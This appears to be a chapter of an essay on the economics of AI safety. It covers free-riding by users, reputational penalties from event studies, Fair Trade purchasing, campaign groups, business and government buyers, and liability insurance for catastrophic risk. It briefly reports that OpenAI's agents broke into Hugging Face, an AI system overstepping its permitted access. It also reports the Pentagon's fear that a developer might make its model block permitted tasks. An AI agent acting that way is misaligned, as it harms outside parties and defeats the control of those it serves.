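Suppose a developer charges one user $3 more and spends the money on guarding its model weights. This prevents $30 of expected harm, which is the damage a theft would do multiplied by the reduction in its probability, spread evenly over 300 million people. The total benefit is ten times what the user paid, but her own share is a ten-millionth of a dollar. If she cares only about herself, she will choose a cheaper developer even if she knows exactly how much good her $3 would do.

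If all 300 million people paid $3, and each payment did as much good as the first, they would prevent $9 billion of harm, or $30 per person, leaving everyone $27 better off. But anyone who kept her $3 would lose only a ten-millionth of a dollar's worth of protection, so self-interest leads everyone to keep the money.

Most people care about others to some extent. Let α be the weight a user gives to a dollar that somebody else loses, where 1 means she minds it as much as losing a dollar herself and 0 means she doesn't mind at all. Let b be the probability, in her opinion, that her $3 will really pay for the promised safety work and that the work will succeed. Leaving out her own tiny share, she pays only if

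α × b × $30 ≥ $3, or αb ≥ 0.1

| Weight on others' losses (α) | Confidence she needs before paying (b) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10% |
| 0.5 | 20% |
| 0.2 | 50% |
| 0.1 | 100% |
| 0.05 | Never pays |

Better information can still help. A user with an α of 0.2 will not pay if she is 30 per cent confident in the developer, but she will if a good certificate raises her confidence to 60 per cent. No certificate can persuade a user whose α is below 0.1 to pay, unless it shows that the work prevents more than $30 of harm.

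A user's $3 can reduce harm on average even though developers set safety budgets for the whole company and her subscription alone probably won't change them. Suppose a developer hires another $3 million security team whenever it gains a million subscribers, and each team prevents $30 million of harm. Only one in a million new subscribers triggers a hire, but subscribing still prevents $30 of harm on average. The user has a better reason to keep her money if she suspects that the budget does not depend on subscriptions at all.

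### Do polluters lose their customers?

Pollution is a much older example of diffuse harm. *Environmental Violations, Legal Penalties, and Reputation Costs* (Lott, Karpoff and Rankine, 1999) describes an electroplating company that dumps toxic chemicals into a storm sewer. The dumping harms fishermen downstream, but they cannot boycott the company if they never bought from it. Its customers could boycott it, but the dumping does not reduce the quality of their metal.

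Some economists expected pollution to hurt a company's business anyway. As Lott and colleagues explain, customers who care about the environment might organise a boycott, and employees might want higher pay to work there. A waste company with a bad record might find it harder to get a site for its next incinerator.

Researchers have looked for these costs with event studies, which measure how a company's share price reacts to news. Suppose the shares of a $10 billion company normally move in line with the stock market. If they fall 3 per cent on bad news while the market falls 1 per cent, the news seems to have cost the company 2 per cent of its value, or $200 million. If investors expect it to pay $50 million in fines, compensation and clean-up costs, economists treat the remaining $150 million as the reputational penalty, the loss from reduced custom and trust.

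Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly (2005), in *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations*, found that polluters' share prices fell significantly, but by about as much as the legal penalties could explain. According to a summary of the same title by Mirova, an asset manager, the study covered 478 violations between 1980 and 2000. The summary reports that share values fell by an average of 1.69 per cent when the press first reported an allegation, and by 1.58 per cent when it first reported formal charges.

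Karpoff and colleagues knew the penalties in 148 cases. The average fine or damage award was $13.2 million, and the average bill for clean-up or compliance was $93.6 million, in 2000 dollars. Together, these penalties averaged 2.26 per cent of a company's market value, but share values in these cases fell by only 0.62 per cent. The fall may have been smaller partly because the newspaper first reported some cases when the company settled. In their earlier work, Lott and colleagues suggested that investors usually know about a case by then. When those cases are excluded, legal penalties explained about four-fifths of the fall in value, and the rest was small enough that it could have arisen by chance. By contrast, when companies defrauded the people they traded with, lost reputation accounted for over 90 per cent of the cost.

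Share values fell more when the eventual fine or damage award was larger, but the size of the fall did not depend on the type of environmental harm. If customers had been punishing companies for the damage itself, the type of damage would probably have mattered.

Brady, Evans and Wehrly (2019), in *Reputational penalties for environmental violations*, repeated the original analysis and confirmed it. They then studied more recent violations and again found no significant reputational penalty on average. Share prices also reacted less than before. The average legal penalty, the main sanction on polluters, was larger than before but smaller relative to the companies' value.

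*Effects of harmful environmental events on reputations of firms* (Jones and Rubin, 2001) examined 73 harmful events involving oil and electricity companies between 1970 and 1992 and found no significant overall reaction in the companies' share prices. Jones and Rubin concluded that markets punish firms only for harming their customers or suppliers.

The agreement among these studies is weaker evidence than it looks, because Wehrly worked on two of them and the periods they cover overlap. Many American households in Jones and Rubin's period also had only one electricity company available, so they could not have left a polluter. Drivers, however, could easily have bought another brand of petrol.

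### Harming customers and harming outsiders

Polluters differ from fraudsters in many ways besides whom they harm. A closer comparison would be between companies that harmed their customers and companies that harmed outsiders, all in the same industry and under the same regulator. Armour, Mayer and Polo (2015), in *Regulatory Sanctions and Reputational Damage in Financial Markets*, came close to this with British cases from 2001 to January 2011. Regulators then usually announced nothing until they had finished an investigation and set the penalty, so investors learned about the misconduct and its legal cost on the same day.

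Armour and colleagues started with 341 announcements, of which 83 concerned listed companies or their subsidiaries. They dropped 43 of these, mostly because news had leaked early, other news about the company came out at the same time, or the regulator did not state the amount of compensation. In 26 of the remaining 40 cases, the company had harmed its customers or investors, for example by selling them unsuitable financial products. In the other 14, it had harmed outsiders, for example by manipulating share prices or failing to guard against money laundering by its clients.

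| | Company harmed customers or investors | Company harmed outsiders |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 26 | 14 |
| Average change in share value over three days | −2.62% | +0.24% |
| Average fine, as a share of the company's value | 0.13% | 0.19% |
| Average compensation | 0.18% | None |
| Reputational gain or loss | −2.31% | +0.43% |

For a company worth £10 billion, the reputational loss from harming customers or investors would be £231 million. The small gain after harming outsiders was not statistically significant. Armour and colleagues suggest that investors may have been relieved that the regulator had not found something worse. With only 14 cases, the study could also have missed a modest loss. But the difference between the two groups was statistically significant, and remained so after the researchers controlled for company size, penalty size, the financial crisis and whether the company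 was a financial firm.

Both kinds of misconduct have counterparts in AI. A bank that does not check its clients for money laundering resembles a developer that does not monitor its users for hacking. The bank's honest customers get the same service either way. Some of the companies that harmed their customers had failed to protect confidential information, much as a developer might leak its users' conversations. If AI users behave like bank customers, a developer would lose a lot of money over a leak of conversations but might lose almost none, beyond any legal penalty, for helping criminals attack strangers.

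Lawmakers could make up for the missing reputational penalty with larger fines. The average fine for harming outsiders would have had to be about 14 times as large (2.62 divided by 0.19) to match the average loss to companies that harmed customers or investors. Armour and colleagues argue in a VoxEU column that penalties should be much greater when the victims are outsiders. They note that regulators later imposed far larger sanctions on banks for misconduct involving foreign exchange and the benchmark interest rate LIBOR.

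Event studies measure what investors expect, not what customers do. Investors can be wrong, especially about a boycott that grows slowly, though Armour and colleagues found that share prices did not recover in the ten days after the announcement. The method also cannot separate lost customers from other costs, such as more expensive loans. Armour and colleagues checked whether companies were simply losing the profits from a practice they had to stop. If so, the losses should have been larger when the misconduct had clearly been profitable, but they were not.

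The studies also include only misconduct that somebody exposed, so we cannot use them to estimate the probability that misconduct is detected. And their method requires a traded share price, which neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had during the ChatGPT boycott or the break-in at Hugging Face.

### Shoppers who pay to help strangers

People sometimes pay more for a product because it helps somebody else. Fair Trade coffee is a good test, because farmers receive the benefit and the label does not change the taste. In a 2006 survey of American coffee buyers, over 75 per cent said they would pay at least 50 cents more per pound for Fair Trade coffee, and more than half said they would pay at least a dollar more. *Consumer Demand for Fair Trade* (Hainmueller, Hiscox and Sequeira, 2015) examined what shoppers did with their own money.

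Researchers ran two experiments in 26 American supermarkets. In the first, they put a small Fair Trade label on the bins of two popular coffees and compared it with a label that looked the same but gave only the brand name. Each store displayed one label for four weeks and then the other, in random order. Sales of the coffees were almost 10 per cent higher with the Fair Trade label, so shoppers would have bought about ten of every eleven pounds of the labelled coffee without it.

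In the second experiment, the stores raised the price of each coffee by a dollar a pound for four weeks, with a sign that linked the higher price to Fair Trade. Sales of the more expensive coffee stayed fairly steady when its price rose from $11.99 to $12.99. Sales of the cheaper coffee fell by 30 per cent when it went from $10.99 to $11.99, as shoppers switched to cheap coffees without the label. The stores' revenue from the cheaper coffee would have fallen by about 24 per cent.

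AI developers may face a similar split among their customers. A professional with an expensive subscription might pay a few dollars more for safety, while someone who chose the cheapest plan might leave over the same increase.

Laboratory experiments can test whether people care about others when they are certain their choices have an effect. Bartling, Weber and Yao (2015), in *Do Markets Erode Social Responsibility?*, set up a market in which the cheapest way to make a product harmed third parties, while a more expensive way reduced the harm. In their first study, in Switzerland, many firms and consumers cared enough about third parties to persistently avoid the harmful version, and the responsible version sold at a higher price.

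A 2019 follow-up experiment by Bartling and others is closer to the free-rider example. According to *Do Markets Erode Social Responsibility?*, an entry in FORRT's database of replications, the experiment replicated the earlier result and found that people's willingness to avoid harm depended only slightly on whether the harm was concentrated or spread out. This fits the condition αb ≥ 0.1. Spreading $30 of harm over more people removes the user's selfish reason to prevent it, but the total, which matters to somebody who cares about others, stays the same. Still, no laboratory can spread a real loss over 300 million people, and participants may feel more responsible when researchers have told them exactly what each choice will do.

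Income also seems to matter. In another laboratory market, Bartling, Valero and Weber varied how much money consumers had, and richer consumers chose the socially responsible product for a larger share of their purchases. Well-paid professionals might therefore be more likely to pay for safety than students on free plans.

### What coffee has that AI safety lacks

Fair Trade shoppers can rely on an established label, backed by nonprofit organisations that inspect farms, examine contracts and follow the coffee from farm to shop. In laboratory experiments, the researchers guarantee that the responsible product does less harm. AI users have no comparable guarantee about precautions that protect the public, so even generous users may not trust these precautions enough to pay for them.

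But a trusted label can also sell products without good evidence that it achieves its purpose. When Hainmueller and colleagues wrote, researchers had made only crude assessments of how much farmers gained from Fair Trade. The experiment raised the price by a dollar a pound, but the standard premium for farmers was only 20 cents. A shopper who thought the whole dollar reached a farmer would have greatly overestimated the good she was doing. A safety label could likewise attract generous customers to a developer that spent only a small part of their money on safety.

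Fair Trade also has identifiable beneficiaries. A shopper can picture a coffee farmer, and an inspector can visit one. If better security prevents the theft of a model, nobody can say who would have been harmed or whether a theft would have happened without it. Given the follow-up result from Bartling and others, this uncertainty may be a bigger obstacle than the number of people who share the benefit.

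Fair Trade had just over 3 per cent of the American retail coffee market when the researchers wrote, but it could still help the farmers it reached, because each pound sold can help somebody. A careful AI developer with 3 per cent of its market would do less for the public, because people would still be exposed to other developers' carelessness. Suppose five developers each have an independent 1 per cent chance of causing a disaster this year. The chance of at least one disaster is about 4.9 per cent. If one developer halves its risk, that chance falls only to about 4.4 per cent.

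Fair Trade shoppers also gave up very little. At the usual prices, the labelled coffees cost no more than similar unlabelled ones, and sales rose by less than 10 per cent. An AI user who prefers a careful developer may have to wait longer for new features or use a less capable model. A programmer whose income depends on the model could lose far more than a dollar this way.

### When the user is one of the victims

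Many precautions protect both the user and the public. Suppose the $3 of security work from the earlier example also saves the user $2 in expected losses, because it makes her own conversations harder to steal. She then pays if

b × ($2 + α × $30) ≥ $3

If she is certain that the work will succeed, an α of about 0.03 is enough for her to pay, compared with 0.1 when only the public benefits. If the work saved her $3 or more, she would pay even if she cared about no one else. A developer could therefore fund some public protection by selling it together with something customers want for themselves.

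Sales of organic food are consistent with this. Many people buy it for their own health as well as for the environment. In 2011, Americans spent about 40 times as much on organic goods as on Fair Trade goods. Organic certification covers many more products, though, so the difference in motives can explain only part of the gap.

The developer still decides how to spend the money. With $3 per user, it could either encrypt stored conversations or guard its model weights. Encryption might save each user $4 and do nothing for outsiders, while guarding the weights could save the public $30. A self-interested and fully informed user would reward encryption. Competition over safety could then make AI safer for customers without reducing the risk to the public.

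Customers may also see a company's carelessness towards the public as a sign that they themselves are at risk. Lott and colleagues cite Cohen's (1992) argument that customers might doubt the quality or safety of a company's products if they learned that it had dumped waste or falsified documents. The weak reputational penalties for pollution suggest that customers do not often reason this way. They might do so more readily with AI, since the same security staff may protect both the model's weights and the customers' conversations.

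In the Volkswagen scandal, the extra exhaust fumes harmed the public, but the company had also deceived the people who bought its cars. The fall in demand for other German cars may therefore reflect distrust more than concern about pollution.

Even when a catastrophe could kill the user, most of the harm falls on other people. Suppose she values her own survival at $10 million, and her $3 reduces the chance of a disaster that kills everyone by one in a trillion. Her own expected benefit is a thousandth of a cent. If the world's 8 billion people value their lives as she does, the total benefit is $80,000, so she would pay even if α, the weight she gives other people's losses, were tiny. But nobody can measure such a small change in risk. If the true reduction were one in a quadrillion, the total benefit would be $80, and she would pay only if α were at least about 0.04. Two equally generous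 people could therefore make opposite choices because they guessed differently about the reduction in risk, and neither could check.

### Paying without making a difference

Some people have moral motives that do not depend on the effect of their purchase. One is the satisfaction of having done something good, which economists call a warm glow. Hainmueller and colleagues mention it as the simplest explanation for buying Fair Trade coffee, though they did not test what motivated shoppers. If supporting a careful developer gives a user a warm glow worth $3, she will pay the extra $3 even if she gives no weight to the $30 of harm it prevents.

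A warm glow, the good feeling people get from contributing, avoids the free-rider problem because people get it only from their own payments. But it may reward the wrong developers. If users feel equally good about supporting $3 worth of protection and $30 worth, a developer has no reason to provide more than $3 worth. Users who pay mainly to feel good also have less reason to check whether a claim is true, which makes safety-washing more profitable. Some evidence suggests that buyers respond to how much good they do. Hainmueller and colleagues cite a study of eBay in which items sold for more when sellers promised part of the money to charity, and the price rose with the amount donated. But those buyers could see the amount, while AI users can't see how much harm a precaution prevents.

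Someone may also pay because she thinks everybody should. If all 300 million people in the example contributed, each would gain $27, so she might think that keeping her $3 would take advantage of the others. This motive is likely to be strongest when she can see that other people are contributing. A single subscriber usually can't see this, but a campaign group can tell her how many people have joined.

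Other people refuse to take part in something they think is wrong. A person might decline to buy a stolen bicycle even though she knows the thief will sell it to someone else. Some people who joined the ChatGPT boycott may have felt this way about military surveillance, whether or not they expected OpenAI to change its contract. But a person can only refuse to take part in conduct she knows about. This motive also gives her no reason to choose the most careful developer over a merely acceptable one, unless she thinks anything less than the best available precautions is wrong.

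## Can organised buyers and campaigners do what single users cannot?

People who would pay for safety only if others did too could sign a pledge that takes effect once enough people join. Suppose a precaution would cost a developer $50 million a year, and the developer earns $100 a year in profit from each subscriber. One subscriber who threatens to leave puts only $100 a year at risk, but 600,000 who threaten to leave together put $60 million a year at risk, so the developer would do better to take the precaution. The subscribers could also split the cost of checking whether it has done so.

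A pledge doesn't solve the free-rider problem, so organisers still depend on people who care about more than their own share of the benefit.

### Why believe a campaign group?

Slee (2007) argues in *Happy Shoes II* that a shoe company would struggle to make money by treating its workers well, even if enough shoppers would pay extra for that, because shoppers cannot check whether it does.

*Saints and Markets* (Feddersen and Gilligan, 2001) models a game between firms, consumers and an activist who supplies the information consumers lack. In this model, the activist can change what firms make and what consumers buy, and can increase the total benefit from trade. Firms may settle on different levels of the hidden quality, so a careful product can survive beside a careless one although buyers can never tell them apart by using them.

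This requires buyers to believe the activist group, which has its own aims. A group that wants to protect the public might mislead users if that reduced harm. Users could still trust some of its claims, as a simple example shows. Suppose two developers have 50 million users each. The careful one causes $1 of public harm per user each year and the careless one causes $3, for a total of $200 million a year. The group knows which is which, and publicly accusing either developer would make 20 million of its users switch to the other.

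| What the group does | Users of the careful developer | Users of the careless developer | Public harm per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says nothing | 50 million | 50 million | $200 million |
| Accuses the careless developer | 70 million | 30 million | $160 million |
| Accuses the careful developer | 30 million | 70 million | $240 million |

The group does best by telling the truth about which developer is worse, even if it dislikes both and doesn't care about their users. But it would gain from exaggerating the difference, because more people would then switch. If it really wanted people to stop using AI, it might accuse both developers whatever it found. Users therefore have more reason to believe a group's ranking of developers than its claims about how dangerous they are, and little reason to believe either if one of the developers pays for the group's work.

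A hostile group's praise can be more informative than its accusations. Suppose users think a developer is equally likely to be careful or careless. The group accuses every careless developer it investigates, but also half of the careful ones. An accusation then raises the probability that the developer is careless from 50 to 67 per cent. If the group investigates and finds nothing to criticise, users can be sure that the developer is careful, because the group would have accused a careless one.

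Campaign groups often know little more than the public does. QuitGPT could tell people about OpenAI's military contract because OpenAI had announced it. QuitGPT would need a leak or an auditor's report to campaign about weak internal monitoring. Few subscribers would read such a report, but a campaign could explain what was wrong and ask them to cancel by a set date.

Campaigns may also be better at punishing a developer than at rewarding its rival. Digiday's *In graphic detail* reports scores from the research company Pulsar for how positively people discussed OpenAI and Anthropic during the Pentagon dispute. OpenAI's score fell from 55.5 to 49.3 out of 100, while Anthropic's rose only from 61.2 to 63.9. These scores cover a single episode and don't measure purchases.

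### Does safety sell to businesses?

Business customers can make a credible threat without a mass campaign. Anthropic's five largest customers each spend, on average, about as much as nine million people with $20 monthly subscriptions. According to The New Republic's *Anthropic’s Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects*, two customers provide about a fifth of the company's revenue. A buyer that large could ask for an inspection before signing a contract and employ people who understand the results.

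Anthropic has long claimed that customers reward safety. In its published company values, it calls for a "race to the top on safety", in which developers compete to build the safest systems. It also describes building reliable, trustworthy and secure systems as a shared responsibility, and adds that "the market agrees".

Anthropic has won many business customers. Digiday reports figures from Ramp, which processes business spending. Among organisations that pay for generative AI, the share using Anthropic rose from 29 to 56 per cent in the year to March 2026, while OpenAI's share slipped slightly to 84 per cent. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon became public only at the end of that period, so most of the company's growth in share must have come earlier.

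These figures show what organisations bought but not why. If both percentages describe the same set of organisations, at least 40 per cent of them paid both developers, so at least 71 per cent of those that paid Anthropic also paid OpenAI. A company that pays both can easily move its spending between them, which makes its threat to leave more believable. But a company that rejected OpenAI's safety practices would presumably have stopped paying for its models.

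Much of Anthropic's growth has come from customers who started small and then bought far more. The Indian Express reports that revenue in the first half of 2026 was $16.3 billion, up from $1.16 billion a year earlier, and that a typical group of existing customers was spending about nine times as much as the year before. These customers had learned how useful Claude was by using it.

Anthropic's prospectus, as quoted by The New Republic, describes adoption in a similar way: "individuals who experience Claude’s value firsthand become advocates within their organizations". An employee who recommends Claude because it saves her time is responding to an experience quality. Safety might matter later, when the company's lawyers and security staff decide whether to approve her request.

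Product quality is also a better explanation than safety for the slower growth that followed. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts third-quarter revenue at $16.8 billion, up 45 per cent from the second quarter. Together with the half-year total, this implies second-quarter growth of roughly 150 per cent. Mowshowitz links the slowdown to users' dislike of several Anthropic models and to an impressive new model from OpenAI. Anthropic struggled relative to OpenAI even though OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face early in the third quarter. The comparison is imperfect because Anthropic had incidents of its own, but it gives no sign that businesses rushed to the developer with a reputation for caution.

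Even if safety does attract business customers, they may, like individual users, mainly want to protect themselves. A bank wants a model that does not leak its clients' records, but it gains much less if the developer also prevents a stranger from using the model to attack a hospital.

The privacy that business customers want can conflict with monitoring that protects the public. Mowshowitz mentions data retention as one of the problems with Anthropic's Fable model. A business may want a developer to delete its conversations immediately, but a developer that keeps them for a while can search them for signs of misuse.

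### When a government buys

A government could use its purchases to support safety, for example by buying only from developers that pass an independent audit. In 2026, the US Defense Department instead used its buying power to punish Anthropic for the limits it put on Claude.

The department had begun using Claude in March 2025 under a usage policy written for government, according to a court petition that Anthropic filed later. The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label* summarises the petition. In September 2025, the department began insisting on "all lawful uses". Anthropic says it agreed to drop every restriction except its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

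The Pentagon describes the restrictions more broadly. Its technology chief, Emil Michael, said on television that Anthropic's terms also ruled out battlefield management and weapons development (quoted in Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk*, 2026).

On 4 March 2026, Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two laws. This did more damage than a cancelled contract, because defence contractors could no longer use Claude in their work for the department, so Anthropic lost business from them as well as from the department. Anthropic says it has lost billions of dollars in business, though Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude* notes that this is the company's own estimate, not a sum set by a court.

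Sympathetic consumers would struggle to make up for a loss of that size. Digiday says Anthropic gave up $200 million by refusing the Pentagon's terms, and replacing that would take about 830,000 new subscribers paying $20 a month for a year. Replacing $2 billion would take more than eight million.

Anthropic challenged the two designations in different courts. In August, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco struck down one. She found that the government had violated the company's right to free speech and wanted to make a public example of it. On 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one.

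According to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), the appeals court majority had no reason to doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions", but held that the law depends on what the company does, not on its motives. Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* quotes the dissent by Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, who wrote that the law does not treat "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" as a supply chain risk.

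The dispute was still unresolved in late November. Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, reports that Anthropic asked the appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case and that the government urged the full court on 18 November to refuse. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the full court to agree to a rehearing, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. Unless the full court overturns the decision, the department can keep Claude out of its systems and its contractors' defence work. The ruling does not stop other federal agencies from buying Claude.

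The Pentagon could read Anthropic's limits in the terms of use. Its dispute with Anthropic, like the ChatGPT boycott, therefore gives developers a reason to announce less.

The Pentagon also could not easily check whether Anthropic would manipulate Claude's design to block tasks the contract allowed. The majority accepted that the department reasonably feared this, though Judge Lin had found no basis for believing that Anthropic would sabotage its model. Despite its enormous budget, the Pentagon, much like an ordinary user, had to decide how far to trust a developer's future conduct.

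A large buyer also has less power when it needs the product. The military used Anthropic's models to support operations in the Iran war even after the talks collapsed, according to Freedom Bunker. In May, Michael described Anthropic's Mythos model, which is good at finding security flaws, as a separate matter for the whole government. A government that wanted to punish a developer for careless safety practices might find it just as hard to give up that developer's best model.

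### What an insurer could charge for

An insurer that covers an AI developer pays when something goes wrong, so it has a reason to check the developer's precautions even if customers show no interest. The simplest way to reward care is to charge careful developers less. Trout lists other tools insurers use. They can leave the developer to pay part of each loss, monitor its conduct, refuse to cover it unless it follows certain practices, and reject a claim if it broke the policy's terms. Some also fund safety research or lobby for stricter laws.

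However, insurance can also make developers less careful, because they have less reason to prevent an accident if somebody else will pay for it. Insurers have also sometimes encouraged clients to tick boxes or hide information to avoid liability. Trout asks when insurers' efforts outweigh these effects. He sees the most potential for insurers to help with catastrophic accidents that harm people other than a company's customers, because market forces already discourage many accidents that harm customers.

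Suppose a developer could pay at most $100 billion in damages, but a disaster would cost $1 trillion. A precaution costing $40 million a year would cut the yearly chance of the disaster from two in 10,000 to one in 10,000, which is worth $100 million a year to society. The table shows what the precaution would save the developer if courts held it liable for the whole loss and premiums equalled the insurer's expected payments.

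| Insurance | Developer's expected saving per year | Does it take the precaution? |
|---|---|---|
| None | $10 million | No |
| $200 billion of cover, with a lower premium for care | $30 million | No |
| $1 trillion of cover, with a lower premium for care | $100 million | Yes |
| $1 trillion of cover, with the same premium for everyone | $0 | No |

Without insurance, the developer ignores nine-tenths of the harm because it could never pay for that share. Economists call such a company judgment-proof. The problem can affect even a very rich developer. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's money on hand at $131 billion, which would cover about an eighth of a trillion-dollar loss.

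A developer in this position would not buy full cover voluntarily. If it had already taken the precaution, a fair premium would be $100 million a year, but without insurance it could expect to pay only $10 million a year in damages. A law might therefore have to require the insurance. A careful developer would then pay $140 million a year for the premium and the precaution together, while a careless one would pay a premium of $200 million.

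The insurer also has to know which developer is careful, and accidents this rare give it almost no data. If five careless developers each had a two in 10,000 chance each year of causing a disaster, the first one would take about 1,000 years on average. Car insurers can learn from millions of crashes, but an AI insurer would have to rely on inspections, tests and expert guesses.

If several insurers compete, the one with the most optimistic guess about the risk can offer the lowest premium and win the contract. Trout notes that insurers have sometimes underpriced risks to gain market share. A developer might then pay too little for its cover and be free to neglect its precautions until a disaster exposed the insurer's mistake.

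Insurers can also run out of money. Premiums of $200 million a year would take 5,000 years to cover one $1 trillion loss. To insure against a loss that large, an insurer would need other investors or the government to promise most of the money, and they might not inspect developers as carefully as an insurer with its own money at stake.

Insurance also does nothing about harm that nobody can make the developer pay for. If criminals use a stolen model to attack hospitals and the victims cannot trace the attack to that model, the insurer pays nothing, so it has no reason to charge more to a developer that guards its weights badly. Trout finds that insurance works best alongside laws that make the developer liable without proof of fault, or that make the developer the only party victims can claim from.

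Trout proposes requiring a few major developers to insure against the catastrophes that ordinary policies usually exclude. A single specialised insurer would cover them all, so a developer could not switch to a more lenient insurer. He would forbid a developer from using an insurer that it owns and that covers only its own risks, because such an insurer would provide neither outside money nor independent inspection.

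He thinks the insurer would ideally be a mutual, a company owned by the developers it insures. If five developers shared losses equally, one developer's $10 billion accident would cost each of them $2 billion. Each would therefore have a reason to find out whether the others were careful, and they would understand the technology better than most outsiders. But they might agree on lenient rules, because strict ones would apply to their own work too.
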